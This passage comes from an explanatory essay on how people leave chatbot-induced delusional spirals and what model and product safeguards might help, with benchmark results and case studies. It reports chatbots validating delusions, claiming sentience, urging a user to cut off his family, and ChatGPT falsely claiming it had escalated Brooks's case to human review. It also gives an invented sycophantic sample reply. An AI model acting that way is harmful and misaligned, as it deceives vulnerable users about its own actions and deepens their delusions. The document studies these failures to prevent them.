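The best figures come from the 185 reports to the Human Line that Morrin and colleagues analysed. Eight mentioned recovery and 30 mentioned continuing symptoms. Most reports mentioned neither, and the form for relatives and friends did not ask about recovery, so these figures do not mean that only 4% of people recover. People writing about themselves reported all eight recoveries, while relatives and others reported 24 of the 30 continuing cases. The clinicians who read the reports often disagreed about which ones described a recovery, with an agreement score of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

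The true number of recoveries is probably higher. Forty-six people described delusions of their own, and someone who reports a delusion as a harm has usually at least begun to doubt it. Symptoms had lasted a median of four months in the 84 reports that gave a duration, but some people still had symptoms when the report was made, so the median doesn't measure how long recovery usually takes.

### A second opinion

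Brooks stopped believing in his theory after another chatbot rejected it. A man whom NPR calls James gave up his belief after reading about Brooks in the New York Times. James had spent $900 on a computer to free what he believed was a sentient being from OpenAI, and had kept the plan secret from the company. He was still working on it when he read the article, and within a few paragraphs he recognised his own story. He sent the article to friends, who had known about the project but not how far it had gone, and they replied with sympathy.

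Chad Nicholls, a 49-year-old software engineer, believed for months that he and ChatGPT were training all language models to feel empathy. He listened to it through a headset and talked to it from 6 a.m. until 2 a.m. Then he saw Brooks on CNN. He told Dupré, in *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*, that ChatGPT had made very similar claims to both men, and he wondered, "what are the odds?"

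Learning that a chatbot had given a stranger the same flattering role was enough to end each man's belief in his theory, without any argument against the theory itself. But Brooks says he gets as many emails from people who insist that he was never deluded and was onto something. The emails don't show how often his story helps, because readers it didn't affect had little reason to write.

### Failed predictions and rejected discoveries

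Brooks had begun to doubt before he tried Gemini, because the authorities he warned did not respond. Silence is weak evidence against a discovery, since officials and experts would probably ignore most strangers even if they were right. A failed prediction can be much clearer evidence. In April 2025 Micky Small, a 54-year-old writer, went to a beach for a sunset date with another Los Angeles writer, Aven. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* quotes her as saying she was "flipping out" when nobody came. But believers can explain a failure away, as Q's followers did, and a chatbot can supply an explanation within seconds.

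The Human Line's moderators told Dupré that scientific and mathematical delusions can sometimes be proved wrong, while spiritual and conspiratorial ones are harder to break. This is only their impression, but it is discouraging if true, because the beliefs that are easiest to test seem to be in the minority. In the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, far more of the delusions involved a conscious AI than a discovery.

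### Questioning the chatbot

Some people try to get out by questioning the chatbot that drew them in. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, a news summary, reports that a 42-year-old New York accountant stopped believing he lived in a simulation after he asked ChatGPT follow-up questions. He appears to be Eugene Torres, who, according to Chandra and colleagues, kept spiralling even after he became suspicious of his chatbot. His suspicion and his exit may have come at different times, so his case is poor evidence that questioning a chatbot works.

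More often, the chatbot's answers seem to have protected the belief. Morrin and colleagues found only three reports in which a chatbot challenged someone's beliefs, compared with 59 in which it validated them.

Even a chatbot's admission of fault can mislead. After Brooks had seen through the story, he wanted OpenAI to know. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally", and when he doubted this, it said that his distress had triggered an alert. Adler, who analysed the transcript, found that both claims were false. Brooks also recalls in The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* that ChatGPT told him its top priority was to keep users engaged. Many people will find that more believable than its praise of his mathematics, but it is no better as evidence, because ChatGPT produced both statements in response to what he was saying at the time.

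### Crisis and hospital

In 39 of the 185 reports, the person had gone into hospital, involuntarily in 16 of them. *You're Not Crazy* gives the fullest account of a spiral that ended with hospital treatment. The 26-year-old woman it describes had slept very little and believed she could communicate with her dead brother through ChatGPT. Doctors withheld her stimulant medication, reduced her antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics. Her delusions disappeared, and she went home after seven days. We can't tell how much antipsychotic treatment, stopping the stimulant and sleep each contributed.

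People can keep talking to a chatbot after they are admitted to hospital. The uncle of Human Line founder Etienne Brisson believed that an AI companion he called AlisS could love him. He kept writing to it from a psychiatric hospital, and it replied, "I will never leave you."

### A new model or no access

OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o in August 2025 took a companion away from many people at once. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had "cried all morning". Another user, quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), called the model Hugh and regretted not getting "a chance to say goodbye". People protested again in early 2026, when OpenAI announced it would stop offering GPT-4o to software developers. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests interpreting these protests as grief over a broken attachment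 rather than a considered judgement that the newer models were less capable.

Most of these people were probably not deluded, and losing a model may lead someone to stop using a chatbot without changing any belief. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with an AI companion over more than a year, knowing all along that it was not human. After an update made its replies colder, the user felt rejected, grieved, and stopped using it completely.

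For someone who does not know this, losing access can become part of the delusion. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) includes the case of a 35-year-old Florida man with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia who was attached to a ChatGPT persona named Juliette. He became convinced that she was sentient and that OpenAI had killed her. In his grief he turned violent towards his father, then charged at police with a butcher's knife, and they shot him dead. This is one extreme case, and the man was already seriously ill, but it shows that a belief can persist after the chatbot is gone. Brooks has also seen people who "don't need ChatGPT anymore" because they see their delusion in everything.

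Choosing to give up a chatbot, as opposed to losing it, is not reliable either. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments about compulsive chatbot use, which need not involve any false belief. Cutting down or stopping, often by deleting the app or account, had helped in 13 entries and failed in 15. One person had deleted their ChatGPT account repeatedly and still could not stop. Among role-players, a substitute such as writing or drawing helped in 18 of 19 entries. Spending time with real people helped all four companion users who tried it, but none of the three role-players who did. These numbers are tiny, and people chose their own methods, but the results suggest that what helps depends on what the chatbot was providing.

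### What people feel afterwards

Yang and colleagues call the end of a spiral "the break". One of their interviewees summed it up as "I was just wrong", and another quotation is "Stupid". Brisson thinks people resist this conclusion because nobody wants to admit to having been manipulated. Brooks went from believing he was a world-saving genius to learning that he had been deluded, which he described as "a pretty far crash".

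**Attachment** can outlast the belief. Brisson's uncle now understands that AlisS was not sentient, but he still feels ashamed and empty, and Brisson suspects that part of him wishes it had been real. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, one user told the chatbot that it was just an AI, then excused it because it might not have known it was lying. The user added that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight."

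**Continued use** is common enough that advice to avoid chatbots altogether may not suit everyone. One of Yang and colleagues' interviewees refused to stop because chatbots made them "too productive". Another had tried to get the chatbot to help analyse the spiral. Brooks and Brisson have largely given up AI. Nobody has compared continued use with quitting. Many spirals began with practical tasks, so a plan to use a chatbot only for work would return some people to the kind of use that preceded their spiral.

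The woman in *You're Not Crazy* **relapsed**. After she left hospital, her psychiatrist stopped her antipsychotic and restarted her stimulant. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred, and used it for therapy and for long conversations about a man she liked. Three months after the first episode, and again after losing sleep, she once more believed she was in contact with her brother. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate" than GPT-4o, and her delusions returned largely without its encouragement. She recovered after three days in hospital and planned to use ChatGPT only for work. The less agreeable model did not prevent her relapse, but so much else had changed that her case can't show whether it helped.

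### The Human Line's peer support

The Human Line began as a chat between four people. It had about two dozen active members in July 2025, nearly 200 by the end of the year and about 400 by mid-2026, when around 20 people attended its meetings each week. Its members include people who have been through a spiral, relatives and friends, and a few clinicians and researchers. Sedona.biz quotes a March 2026 Guardian report that more than 60% of members had no history of mental illness. This seems to conflict with Morrin and colleagues' finding that 55% of people who reported their own experience had a psychiatric diagnosis. Members and people who filled in the form are different groups, and relatives may also have left out earlier diagnoses.

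Moderators first meet applicants on a video call. They introduced these calls after people in crisis joined and posted long messages, often written by AI, about their delusions. New members then write an introduction and can read everyone else's. Some only read for a few days, or listen to a meeting with their camera and microphone off, and gradually notice how similar the stories are.

The group runs four video meetings a week, and members are online at all hours so that someone who feels alone at night has an alternative to the chatbot. Supporters use the LEAP method, which stresses empathy, finding points of agreement and working as partners. People who have left a spiral often want to go over their delusions in detail. Hearing this can be painful for someone whose wife or son still believes, so relatives have their own channel and calls. They also join a weekly call with people who have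 left a spiral. James finds the tension in these calls useful because relatives show him where a spiral can lead, and he values hearing disagreement after months of constant flattery.

Some people join the group while still half convinced, go back to their chatbot, and return after three days, a week or longer. Moderators contact them to make sure they know they can come back. Dupré reports that the group has most success with people who have already begun to doubt, and its screening probably favours them. No one has compared its members with similar people who lacked such support, so it is unclear how many would have recovered anyway. Dex, one of its founders, had hoped to find a way to reach his own wife but has given up.

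### Leaving a spiral and leaving a group

Some members of the Human Line compare getting out of a chatbot spiral to leaving a cult. Their feelings afterwards may well be similar, but the obstacles to getting out are different.

| Part of exit | Leaving a group | Leaving a chatbot spiral | Does research on groups carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Members may shun or harass the person | Nobody punishes the person, who can stop with a click | Hardly at all |
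| Source of doubt | Often an outside relationship or a contradiction in the doctrine | Sometimes another chatbot or a news story, but there may be no sceptic nearby | Probably, but nobody has tested it |
| Failure of the leader | Hypocrisy and broken promises drive people out | A promise can fail, but there is no private conduct to expose | Only for broken promises |
| Aftermath | Shame, loss of purpose and grief for people | Shame, loss of purpose and sometimes grief for the chatbot | Yes, since accounts of both agree |
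| Going back | The person usually has to face other members | The person only has to open the app | Poorly; research on compulsive use may be a better guide |

Doubts may be harder to sustain in a chatbot spiral than in a group, because the user can get an immediate answer to them from the source of the belief. A group member who has doubts at night must usually wait to discuss them with someone, and may think further in the meantime. The service can also make leaving feel like a betrayal. Character.AI, for example, warned people who were deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared".

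The known spirals seem to collapse faster than belief in a group does. Brooks needed about half an hour with Gemini, and James a few paragraphs, while some former cult members were still separating mentally from their groups decades after leaving. This is probably partly because Brooks had invested three weeks and Nicholls six months, rather than sixteen years, and neither had to give up a community. But people with a dramatic turning point also make better interview subjects, and Ebaugh's slower stages of doubt may be common among chatbot users whom journalists haven't interviewed.

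Research on groups found that former members relied heavily on outside relationships and that kind responses made it easier for them to admit a mistake. These findings seem the safest to apply to chatbot spirals, and James had friends who responded kindly. The experiments in which chatbots argued people out of conspiracy theories are less certain to apply, because they did not recruit people in delusional spirals. Some of those people are psychotic, and all of them may already trust a different chatbot more. To learn who gets out, researchers would have to ask everyone who contacts a group like the Human Line the same questions each month, including the people its moderators turn away.

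## Safeguards in the model's replies

A family can't change what a cult leader preaches, but a company can change how its chatbot replies. It can train the model differently or give it standing instructions, and either change is a model-level safeguard. What researchers know about entering and leaving belief spirals suggests six of these. Four questions help to judge each one:

1. Which finding about entry or exit suggests it?
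2. Does the mechanism behind that finding exist in a chat?
3. Have researchers tested it on models?
4. What harm could it do?

### How researchers test models' replies

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to real use. It uses 589 stretches of conversation, each up to about 20 messages long, from the chat logs of 18 people who had been through delusional spirals. At each user message, the researchers gave a newer model the conversation so far and collected its reply. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the reply showed a particular behaviour. The table gives the percentage of replies that did.

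| Model | Endorses a delusion | Gives grand significance | Claims or implies sentience | Claims a unique connection | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 13.9 | 0.9 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 22.3 | 27.3 | 6.9 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 33.3 | 50.2 | 12.0 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 49.1 | 66.2 | 25.2 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.1 | 45.4 | 13.4 | 30.0 |
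| Original transcripts | 85.4 | 81.8 | 81.1 | 50.6 | 28.0 |

The last row makes every model look good, because the researchers chose conversations in which the original chatbot had shown the behaviour. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies but did far better when it answered the same messages again. GPT-5.4's improvement over GPT-4o's second attempt is a fairer measure of progress, and it is still very large. Moore and colleagues caution against comparing companies, whose models came out at different times.

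Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, tested five models using a single conversation. One researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious. The researchers then gave each model none, part or all of this conversation, followed by a worrying message, such as one about Lee's plan to stop his medication. They scored each reply by hand for risk and for safety, from 0 to 3.

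Average risk scores were low for GPT-5.2 Instant (0.12) and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.26) and high for GPT-4o (1.51), Gemini 3 Pro (1.60) and Grok 4.1 Fast (1.91). The first two also scored higher on safety, at about 2.4, compared with below 0.7 for the other three. One story is a narrow basis for a ranking, but *SimAI* (2026) used the same scoring framework with 42 simulated users and three of these models and found similar patterns of failure.

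*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) simulated 4,200 conversations in which a user became increasingly distressed and finally spoke of harming themselves or others. To isolate the effect of the delusion, the study matched each delusional user with one who had the same distress but no delusion. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of replies. Llama-3.3-70B, a model that anyone can download and run, did so in 41%, and three smaller downloadable models did so in 53% to 61%.

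In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined delusions along with other problems. Their auditing framework, SIM-VAIL, published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, pairs a chatbot with simulated users who have conditions such as depression or psychosis. In 810 conversations, they found concerning behaviour in most of nine consumer chatbots, though less in newer models, and it usually built up over several turns. They also found that replies that seem supportive in general can reinforce a particular person's problem. For instance, reassurance comforts most people but can keep someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder checking.

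All four tests measure what models write, and none shows whether a better reply would have changed a real person's belief. The companies have since released newer models, and these scores may not apply to them.

### Withholding unearned praise

Feeling important draws people into both groups and belief spirals, and a chatbot can make a user feel important in every message. GPT-5.4's replies attributed grand significance to users or their ideas much less often than GPT-4o's did, but this measure was one of the less reliable ones in the original study of the logs.

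Praise may matter less than going along with the belief. Nicholls and colleagues scored flattery separately from accepting a delusion as true, and the two did not consistently occur together. GPT-4o flattered Lee only mildly, at 1.00 out of 3, but scored 2.13 for accepting his delusions. Aquilina and colleagues found that the longer a chatbot had accepted a delusional user's premises, the less likely it was to direct the user to help. They suggest that each unchallenged premise adds to a "narrative debt", which makes it harder to change course in a crisis. If so, stopping a chatbot from calling a theory brilliant would help less than stopping it from working out the theory's consequences.

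Clinicians who treat psychosis try to acknowledge a person's distress without agreeing with the delusion. Aquilina and colleagues call this non-collusive empathy. A chatbot might say that being followed sounds frightening, without confirming that anyone is following the user.

Users who don't like a model's answer may move to a more agreeable one. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the chatbot that took their side, and many users demanded GPT-4o back when OpenAI replaced it. None of the four tests can measure this risk, because they used simulated users or old chat logs, so no real user could switch models. But a model can be both safe and warm, since warmth varied independently of risk and safety in Nicholls and colleagues' scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 were about equally safe in Aquilina and colleagues' simulations, but Claude's replies dismissed users' feelings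 more, scoring 0.71 against 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 2. Human raters often disagreed about this measure. If the difference is real, GPT-5.5's manner is probably better, since a user who feels dismissed has more reason to leave.

### Not claiming sentience or a unique bond

The reason for this safeguard is that people in chatbot spirals often come to believe that the AI is conscious. Research on groups offers little guidance here beyond the finding that people can stay attached to a leader after they are no longer attached to the other members.

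Newer models still make such claims, as the table shows. They also express romantic interest, in 21% of GPT-5.4's replies and 31% of Claude Opus 4.7's in the conversations chosen to test this. Small changes in the wording of a message can greatly change the reply. When Lee declared his love with no earlier conversation, Grok replied that it had no emotions. When Nicholls and colleagues changed the message to call the chatbot Anima and mention shared discoveries, Grok replied, "I choose you back."

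Role-play may explain some of these failures. Moore and colleagues read the reasoning that one of Alibaba's Qwen models produced before answering. According to that reasoning, the model shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but "within the narrative" it was alive through the user's love. This distinction would be sensible if the user still saw the conversation as fiction, but a user in a spiral may have stopped seeing it that way weeks earlier.

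A ban on affectionate characters would spoil a lot of harmless fiction, so it seems better for the model to step out of the story when the user appears to believe it. Flatly denying that it has feelings can backfire, because some users decide that the company has forbidden the chatbot to tell the truth, and others feel abandoned. It is also uncertain whether an AI could ever be conscious. The model can avoid arguing about that by explaining that it would produce affectionate words in such a conversation whether or not it felt anything, so the words are not evidence of a bond.

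### Asking what would refute the belief

Jitarth Jadeja left QAnon after checking the one proof that still convinced him. Experiments by Costello and colleagues also suggest that evidence works best when it addresses a person's own reasons for a belief. A chatbot can easily ask for those reasons and for what would count against them. But it can also easily explain away a failed prediction, so the user should decide what would count as failure before looking at the result.

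Moore and colleagues, Nicholls and colleagues, and Aquilina and colleagues did not score whether models ask this question. The nearest measure is how often a reply dismisses evidence against the belief, though avoiding that is a much lower standard than asking for evidence. GPT-5.4 dismissed such evidence in 0.2% of replies, compared with 22.4% in the original transcripts.

The question can be dangerous if the user tests the belief in real life. Nicholls and colleagues counted a reply as a failure if it gave Lee experiments for testing the simulation. When he wanted to stop his medication, GPT-4o advised him to consult whoever prescribed it, but also suggested logging how "the deeper patterns and signals come through" without it. A model should only suggest tests that are safe if the belief is false, such as writing down a prediction or asking a specialist. Even a safe test may not help someone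 with a fixed delusion. Clinicians question such beliefs cautiously because a patient who feels attacked may stop talking to them.

Many claims are also about the user's own life. A model can check a theorem, but it can't check whether a user's ex-husband is reading her emails or her manager is plotting to dismiss her. Such things happen, so a model that treated every report of being watched as a symptom would fail people who really are being stalked. But accepting every report would mean affirming some users' delusions, as the chatbot Sarai did with Jaswant Singh Chail.

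The model can at least separate what the user observed from what the user concluded. A grey car parked outside on three evenings is an observation, and "they have found me" is one explanation of it. The model can take the observation seriously, offer other explanations, and suggest someone who could look into it, such as a neighbour or a stalking helpline. It can do this without deciding whether the fear is justified, because the advice would be reasonable either way.

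### Encouraging outside relationships

Former members of groups repeatedly credit someone outside the group with helping them leave. Chatbot users can also get outside help, since most still have relatives or friends and no leader forbids them to call. The chatbot may be the only one in the conversation that can suggest calling them.

Some models have encouraged isolation. When Lee proposed cutting off his family to focus on "the mission", Grok's reply told him to block their texts, change his number and move house if necessary. GPT-4o's reply endorsed hiding his beliefs from his psychiatrist. By contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 directed 67% of the delusional users in Aquilina and colleagues' study to outside support at the first sign of mild distress, and nearly all of them by the middle of the conversation.

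The smaller models in that study recognised distress but often failed to act on it. When the researchers asked them to rate a delusional user's distress in the final stage, the models answered "moderate" at least 88% of the time. Yet one of them, OLMo-3-7B, suggested help in only 8% of its replies at that stage, compared with 37% when the user had no delusion.

Referring users to their families can do harm if the family is violent or shares the belief. Users may also feel dismissed if a chatbot mentions a therapist in every reply. It seems more useful to ask users whom they trust and help them work out what to tell that person. Researchers have counted referrals but have not measured whether users follow them.

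### Offering a way to back down

People find it easier to give up a belief if doing so doesn't humiliate them. A user who gives up a belief in a private chat has no audience but may still feel ashamed. The chatbot can help by admitting its own part in encouraging the belief, which few cult leaders would do.

Nicholls and colleagues found that the safer models, Claude and GPT-5.2, often took responsibility for the earlier replies in Lee's conversation and used the established relationship to support the change of direction. The researchers think this could stop the user from feeling betrayed. That is plausible, but Lee was fictional and no one measured how a real user would react.

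An admission can also mislead, as when ChatGPT falsely told Allan Brooks that it had reported his case internally. A model should admit only what the conversation shows, for example that it called an untested idea a breakthrough. It should not invent a motive or promise that the company will investigate.

### A poor reply and a better one

In this invented example, a man has been discussing earthquakes with a chatbot for two weeks. He writes: "The tide tables predict earthquakes, and the survey office is ignoring my emails because they know. You said this was a breakthrough. I'm handing in my notice tomorrow."

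A poor reply would be: "Their silence speaks volumes. You've seen a pattern that trained scientists missed, and it takes rare courage to act on it. Nobody understands this work the way we do. Let's draft your resignation letter."

A better one would be: "I was wrong to call this a breakthrough, because neither of us had tested it. I then kept adding to the theory when I should have questioned it. I can't tell why the office hasn't answered, but offices ignore plenty of emails, so the silence doesn't show that they know anything. Earthquakes happen somewhere every day, so a fair test needs a region, a size and dates that you write down in advance. If your next ten predictions do no better than ten random dates, would you drop the idea? I hope you won't resign over it now. Many sensible people would have been convinced by replies like mine. Is there someone you trust who could look at this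 with you today? And how have you been sleeping?"

The better reply gives the man a reason other than stupidity for having been wrong, without diagnosing him or claiming to know what staff at the survey office are thinking. If he answered that he hadn't slept for three days, or that he was going to the office to make them listen, the next reply should drop the earthquake predictions and address his safety, other people's safety and urgent help.

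### Staying consistent in long conversations

Mehta and colleagues found in the chat logs that once a chatbot has endorsed a belief, it tends to keep endorsing it. This consistency is part of the problem. A model needs to apply the same standard of evidence to the five-hundredth message as to the first, even if that means contradicting its earlier replies.

In Nicholls and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no earlier conversation to 2.12 with all of it. At the start, it denied being conscious when asked, but after the full conversation its reply described "an emergent mind". The safety scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 rose as the conversation got longer. Nicholls and colleagues conclude that a safe model treats the earlier dialogue as evidence to evaluate, while an unsafe one adopts the worldview expressed in it.

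Moore and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4 were less reassuring. When they added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. After they allowed for how often the chatbot had already behaved in these ways, an extra 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and relationship behaviour, such as expressing romantic interest, by about 6.

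The two studies tested different models, but their results may also differ because of the conversations they used. Lee's conversation became more obviously alarming as it went on, so a longer extract contained more warning signs. In a real log, another hundred messages might be mostly affectionate or technical and make the delusion seem more normal. Real logs are the better guide to ordinary use, so the improvement Nicholls and colleagues saw offers little reassurance.

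Aquilina and colleagues tried several instructions on the four downloadable models. Asking the model to assess the user's distress before replying made it less likely to enable harm, but the benefit disappeared when the user was delusional. The only approach that significantly reduced agreement with delusions was to have the model first assess whether the user was delusional, then write itself a recommendation for how to respond. *AI Psychosis* (2026) similarly reports that the escalation weakened when a model was told how delusional the user's last message was. Both methods depend on recognising a delusion correctly.

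A sudden change in a chatbot's manner can be risky for someone who is attached to it. The Florida man who believed that OpenAI had killed Juliette is an extreme example. A model that corrects its earlier replies should probably keep the same tone and explain what has changed.

### Unusual beliefs are not illnesses

Aquilina and colleagues asked models to spot delusions, and the models often got it wrong. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional messages. Llama-3.1-8B made the opposite mistake, classifying 62% of the messages from distressed but non-delusional users as delusional. In a real service, the second error would mean treating many sad or anxious people as though they were losing touch with reality.

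Safeguards against delusion pose a particular risk to religious and spiritual users. Someone who believes that God answers prayers, or that a dead parent is still near, usually shares that belief with many other people and may draw great comfort from it. Even a good test can fail to separate such beliefs from delusions. Moore and colleagues count metaphysical themes as delusional behaviour, and these appeared in 41% of GPT-5.4's replies in the relevant conversations, while only 1.2% of its replies in another set endorsed a delusion. Much of the model's overall score for delusional behaviour therefore comes from talk that could be harmless with another user. If a company trained its model to bring that score to zero, the model might refuse to discuss the soul.

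How a person is doing seems a better guide to whether they need an intervention than how strange their belief is. Someone who enjoys talking about reincarnation doesn't need one if they sleep normally and see friends. But a person with an ordinary business plan does need one if they have stopped sleeping, hide the conversations and are about to give away their savings. However, a model that relies on signs of harm will miss people who don't mention them.

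### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version already included many of these safeguards. It told models not to be sycophantic, to support users' ties to other people, and to acknowledge the feelings of someone with signs of delusion or mania without reinforcing ungrounded beliefs.

A year later, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Two of them are directly relevant to spirals. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Under a new subsection, models should use conversations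 and memories as evidence of what people intend. This needs care in a spiral, because those records include the chatbot's own earlier endorsements.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes the new Spec's warnings against two opposite mistakes. A model fails the user if it "optimizes for immediate approval", but it risks paternalism if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. It should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more deliberately, and leave the decision to them. With the man with the tide tables, the model would say plainly that his theory is untested and urge him to wait, but it wouldn't pretend to be unable to write a resignation letter. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Spirals are difficult because the belief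 may have changed what the user wants.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgement than on rules. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to flatter people or encourage a reliance they wouldn't endorse on reflection. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while helping the person find other sources. Anthropic's standing instructions for its Claude apps, published in August 2025, are more specific. If Claude notices possible signs of mania or psychosis, it should avoid reinforcing any related beliefs, share its concerns openly and suggest that the person talk to a professional or someone they trust. Claude should also watch for problems that only become clear as a conversation develops.

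It is hard to tell how much such documents change a model's behaviour. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 came out before OpenAI's latest revision, so their scores can't show its effect. Nicholls and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 through the developer interface, without the instructions Claude receives in Anthropic's app, so its good scores must come mainly from training. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that researchers almost never test the apps people use.

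## Safeguards in the product

A company can also create product-level safeguards by changing what the service remembers about a user, how long a session can run, or whether any person learns that something is wrong. The four questions asked about a model's replies apply to these safeguards too, except that the third now requires evidence from people using the service. Little such evidence exists, and most of what companies have published concerns ChatGPT.

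| Feature | Finding that suggests it | Availability in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on memory | Stored profiles made several models more agreeable | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let users turn memory off |
| Fresh start after a long session | Brooks got a clear answer from a chatbot that had not seen the long conversation | OpenAI says it encourages new chats in ChatGPT |
| Break reminders and time limits | People in spirals often talked for most of the day and lost sleep | ChatGPT suggests breaks; Character.AI has limited minors' use |
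| Prompt to seek a second opinion | Another chatbot or a news story ended several spirals | Not among the features OpenAI has announced |
| Trusted contact | Former group members credit people outside the group | ChatGPT, for risk of self-harm only |
| Human review | Nobody at OpenAI noticed Brooks's spiral while it was happening | ChatGPT, mainly for violence and self-harm |
| Referral to peer support | Recovery communities helped former believers | ChatGPT refers people to helplines, not to groups for people leaving spirals |
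| Care when retiring a model | Users grieved for GPT-4o | OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for a time after protests |
| Working channel for reports | Brooks's complaints got generic replies | Companies take complaints, but publish little about how they handle them |

### What failed around Allan Brooks

Adler checked Brooks's transcripts with classifiers, programs that sort messages into categories. OpenAI had developed them with MIT and released them publicly. According to Futurism, the classifiers labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming Brooks's "uniqueness". *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that these percentages come from a sample of 200 messages.

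OpenAI therefore had tools that could have raised an alarm. In an interview for *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025), Adler said their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". It is unclear whether OpenAI was running the tools on live conversations. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

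The percentages alone don't show that the classifiers would have singled Brooks out. Adler applied them to a conversation he already knew had gone wrong, and chatbots often agree with ordinary users too. To find out, OpenAI would also have to run the classifiers on many long, harmless conversations and count the false alarms.

After Brooks stopped believing in his theory, ChatGPT falsely told him that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI. When he asked about the report a few hours later, it replied that the case was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident". Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and knew of no such function, but he found the messages so convincing that he asked the company whether it had added one. OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT can neither start a human review nor see whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation.

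The Florida man who thought OpenAI had killed Juliette also believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to the company's executives. Someone who thinks the right people already know about a problem may stop looking for help. Adler suggests giving the chatbot an up-to-date list of its features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. This is one of the few safeguards a company could test thoroughly before release, and it seems unlikely to do harm.

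Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about the "severe psychological impact" of the experience and offered his transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and the information it stored about him. He objected, and the next reply discussed chatbots' factual errors and suggested that he click the thumbs-down button. He sent more detail and files of excerpts, but still saw no sign that anyone had read them.

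A **working channel for reports** would send complaints like Brooks's to trained staff. Adler acknowledges that OpenAI gets an enormous number of questions and that many support workers are not equipped to help people in crisis. But a detailed complaint from someone who has just come out of a spiral is much stronger evidence than a classifier's output. It usually comes too late to protect the sender, but it can protect others. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that executives were getting emails about strange, revelatory conversations in March 2025, about two months before Brooks asked ChatGPT about pi.

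### Memory and fresh starts

A chatbot's memory can carry a belief, or a persona that supports it, into a new conversation. Turning memory off should reduce this carryover, but nobody has tested whether it shortens a spiral. Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026) describes a lawsuit by Michael Lines, who came to believe that he was Jesus and then that ChatGPT was God. He nearly died, woke up in hospital and logged back in days later. He alleges that ChatGPT then tried to draw him back in. If so, the cause could be stored memory, or the old conversation if he reopened it.

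Erasing everything would also erase any record of the warning signs. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a partial solution called safety summaries. A specially trained model writes short factual notes when a conversation suggests a serious risk, and ChatGPT can use these notes in later chats for a limited time. The notes are separate from the memory that personalises its replies.

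OpenAI tested the notes in simulated cases where the risk became clear only across several conversations. GPT-5.5 Instant's performance improved by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 52% in those involving harm to others. The company did not give the rates before and after, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 4% to 6%. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained mistakes. In a post quoted by Santa Clara University's *About chatbot psychosis*, Adler warned that companies are more inclined to publish results that reflect well on them.

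These notes cover self-harm and violence, but not delusions. A similar note for belief spirals could record that a user had stopped sleeping and was about to resign, but leave out the theory and the persona. The chatbot would then have these warning signs at the start of the next conversation.

Adler also recommends nudging people to end long sessions and **start fresh ones**. OpenAI acknowledges that its safety features can become less reliable in long chats. Brooks's success with Gemini supports the idea, though asking it a neutral question may also have helped. Users can easily undo a fresh start by leaving memory on or pasting in a summary of their theory, as spiralists do with their "spores". A fresh start could also make a safer model less cautious, because the new chat would lack the warning signs that made such models more cautious in Nicholls and colleagues' simulation.

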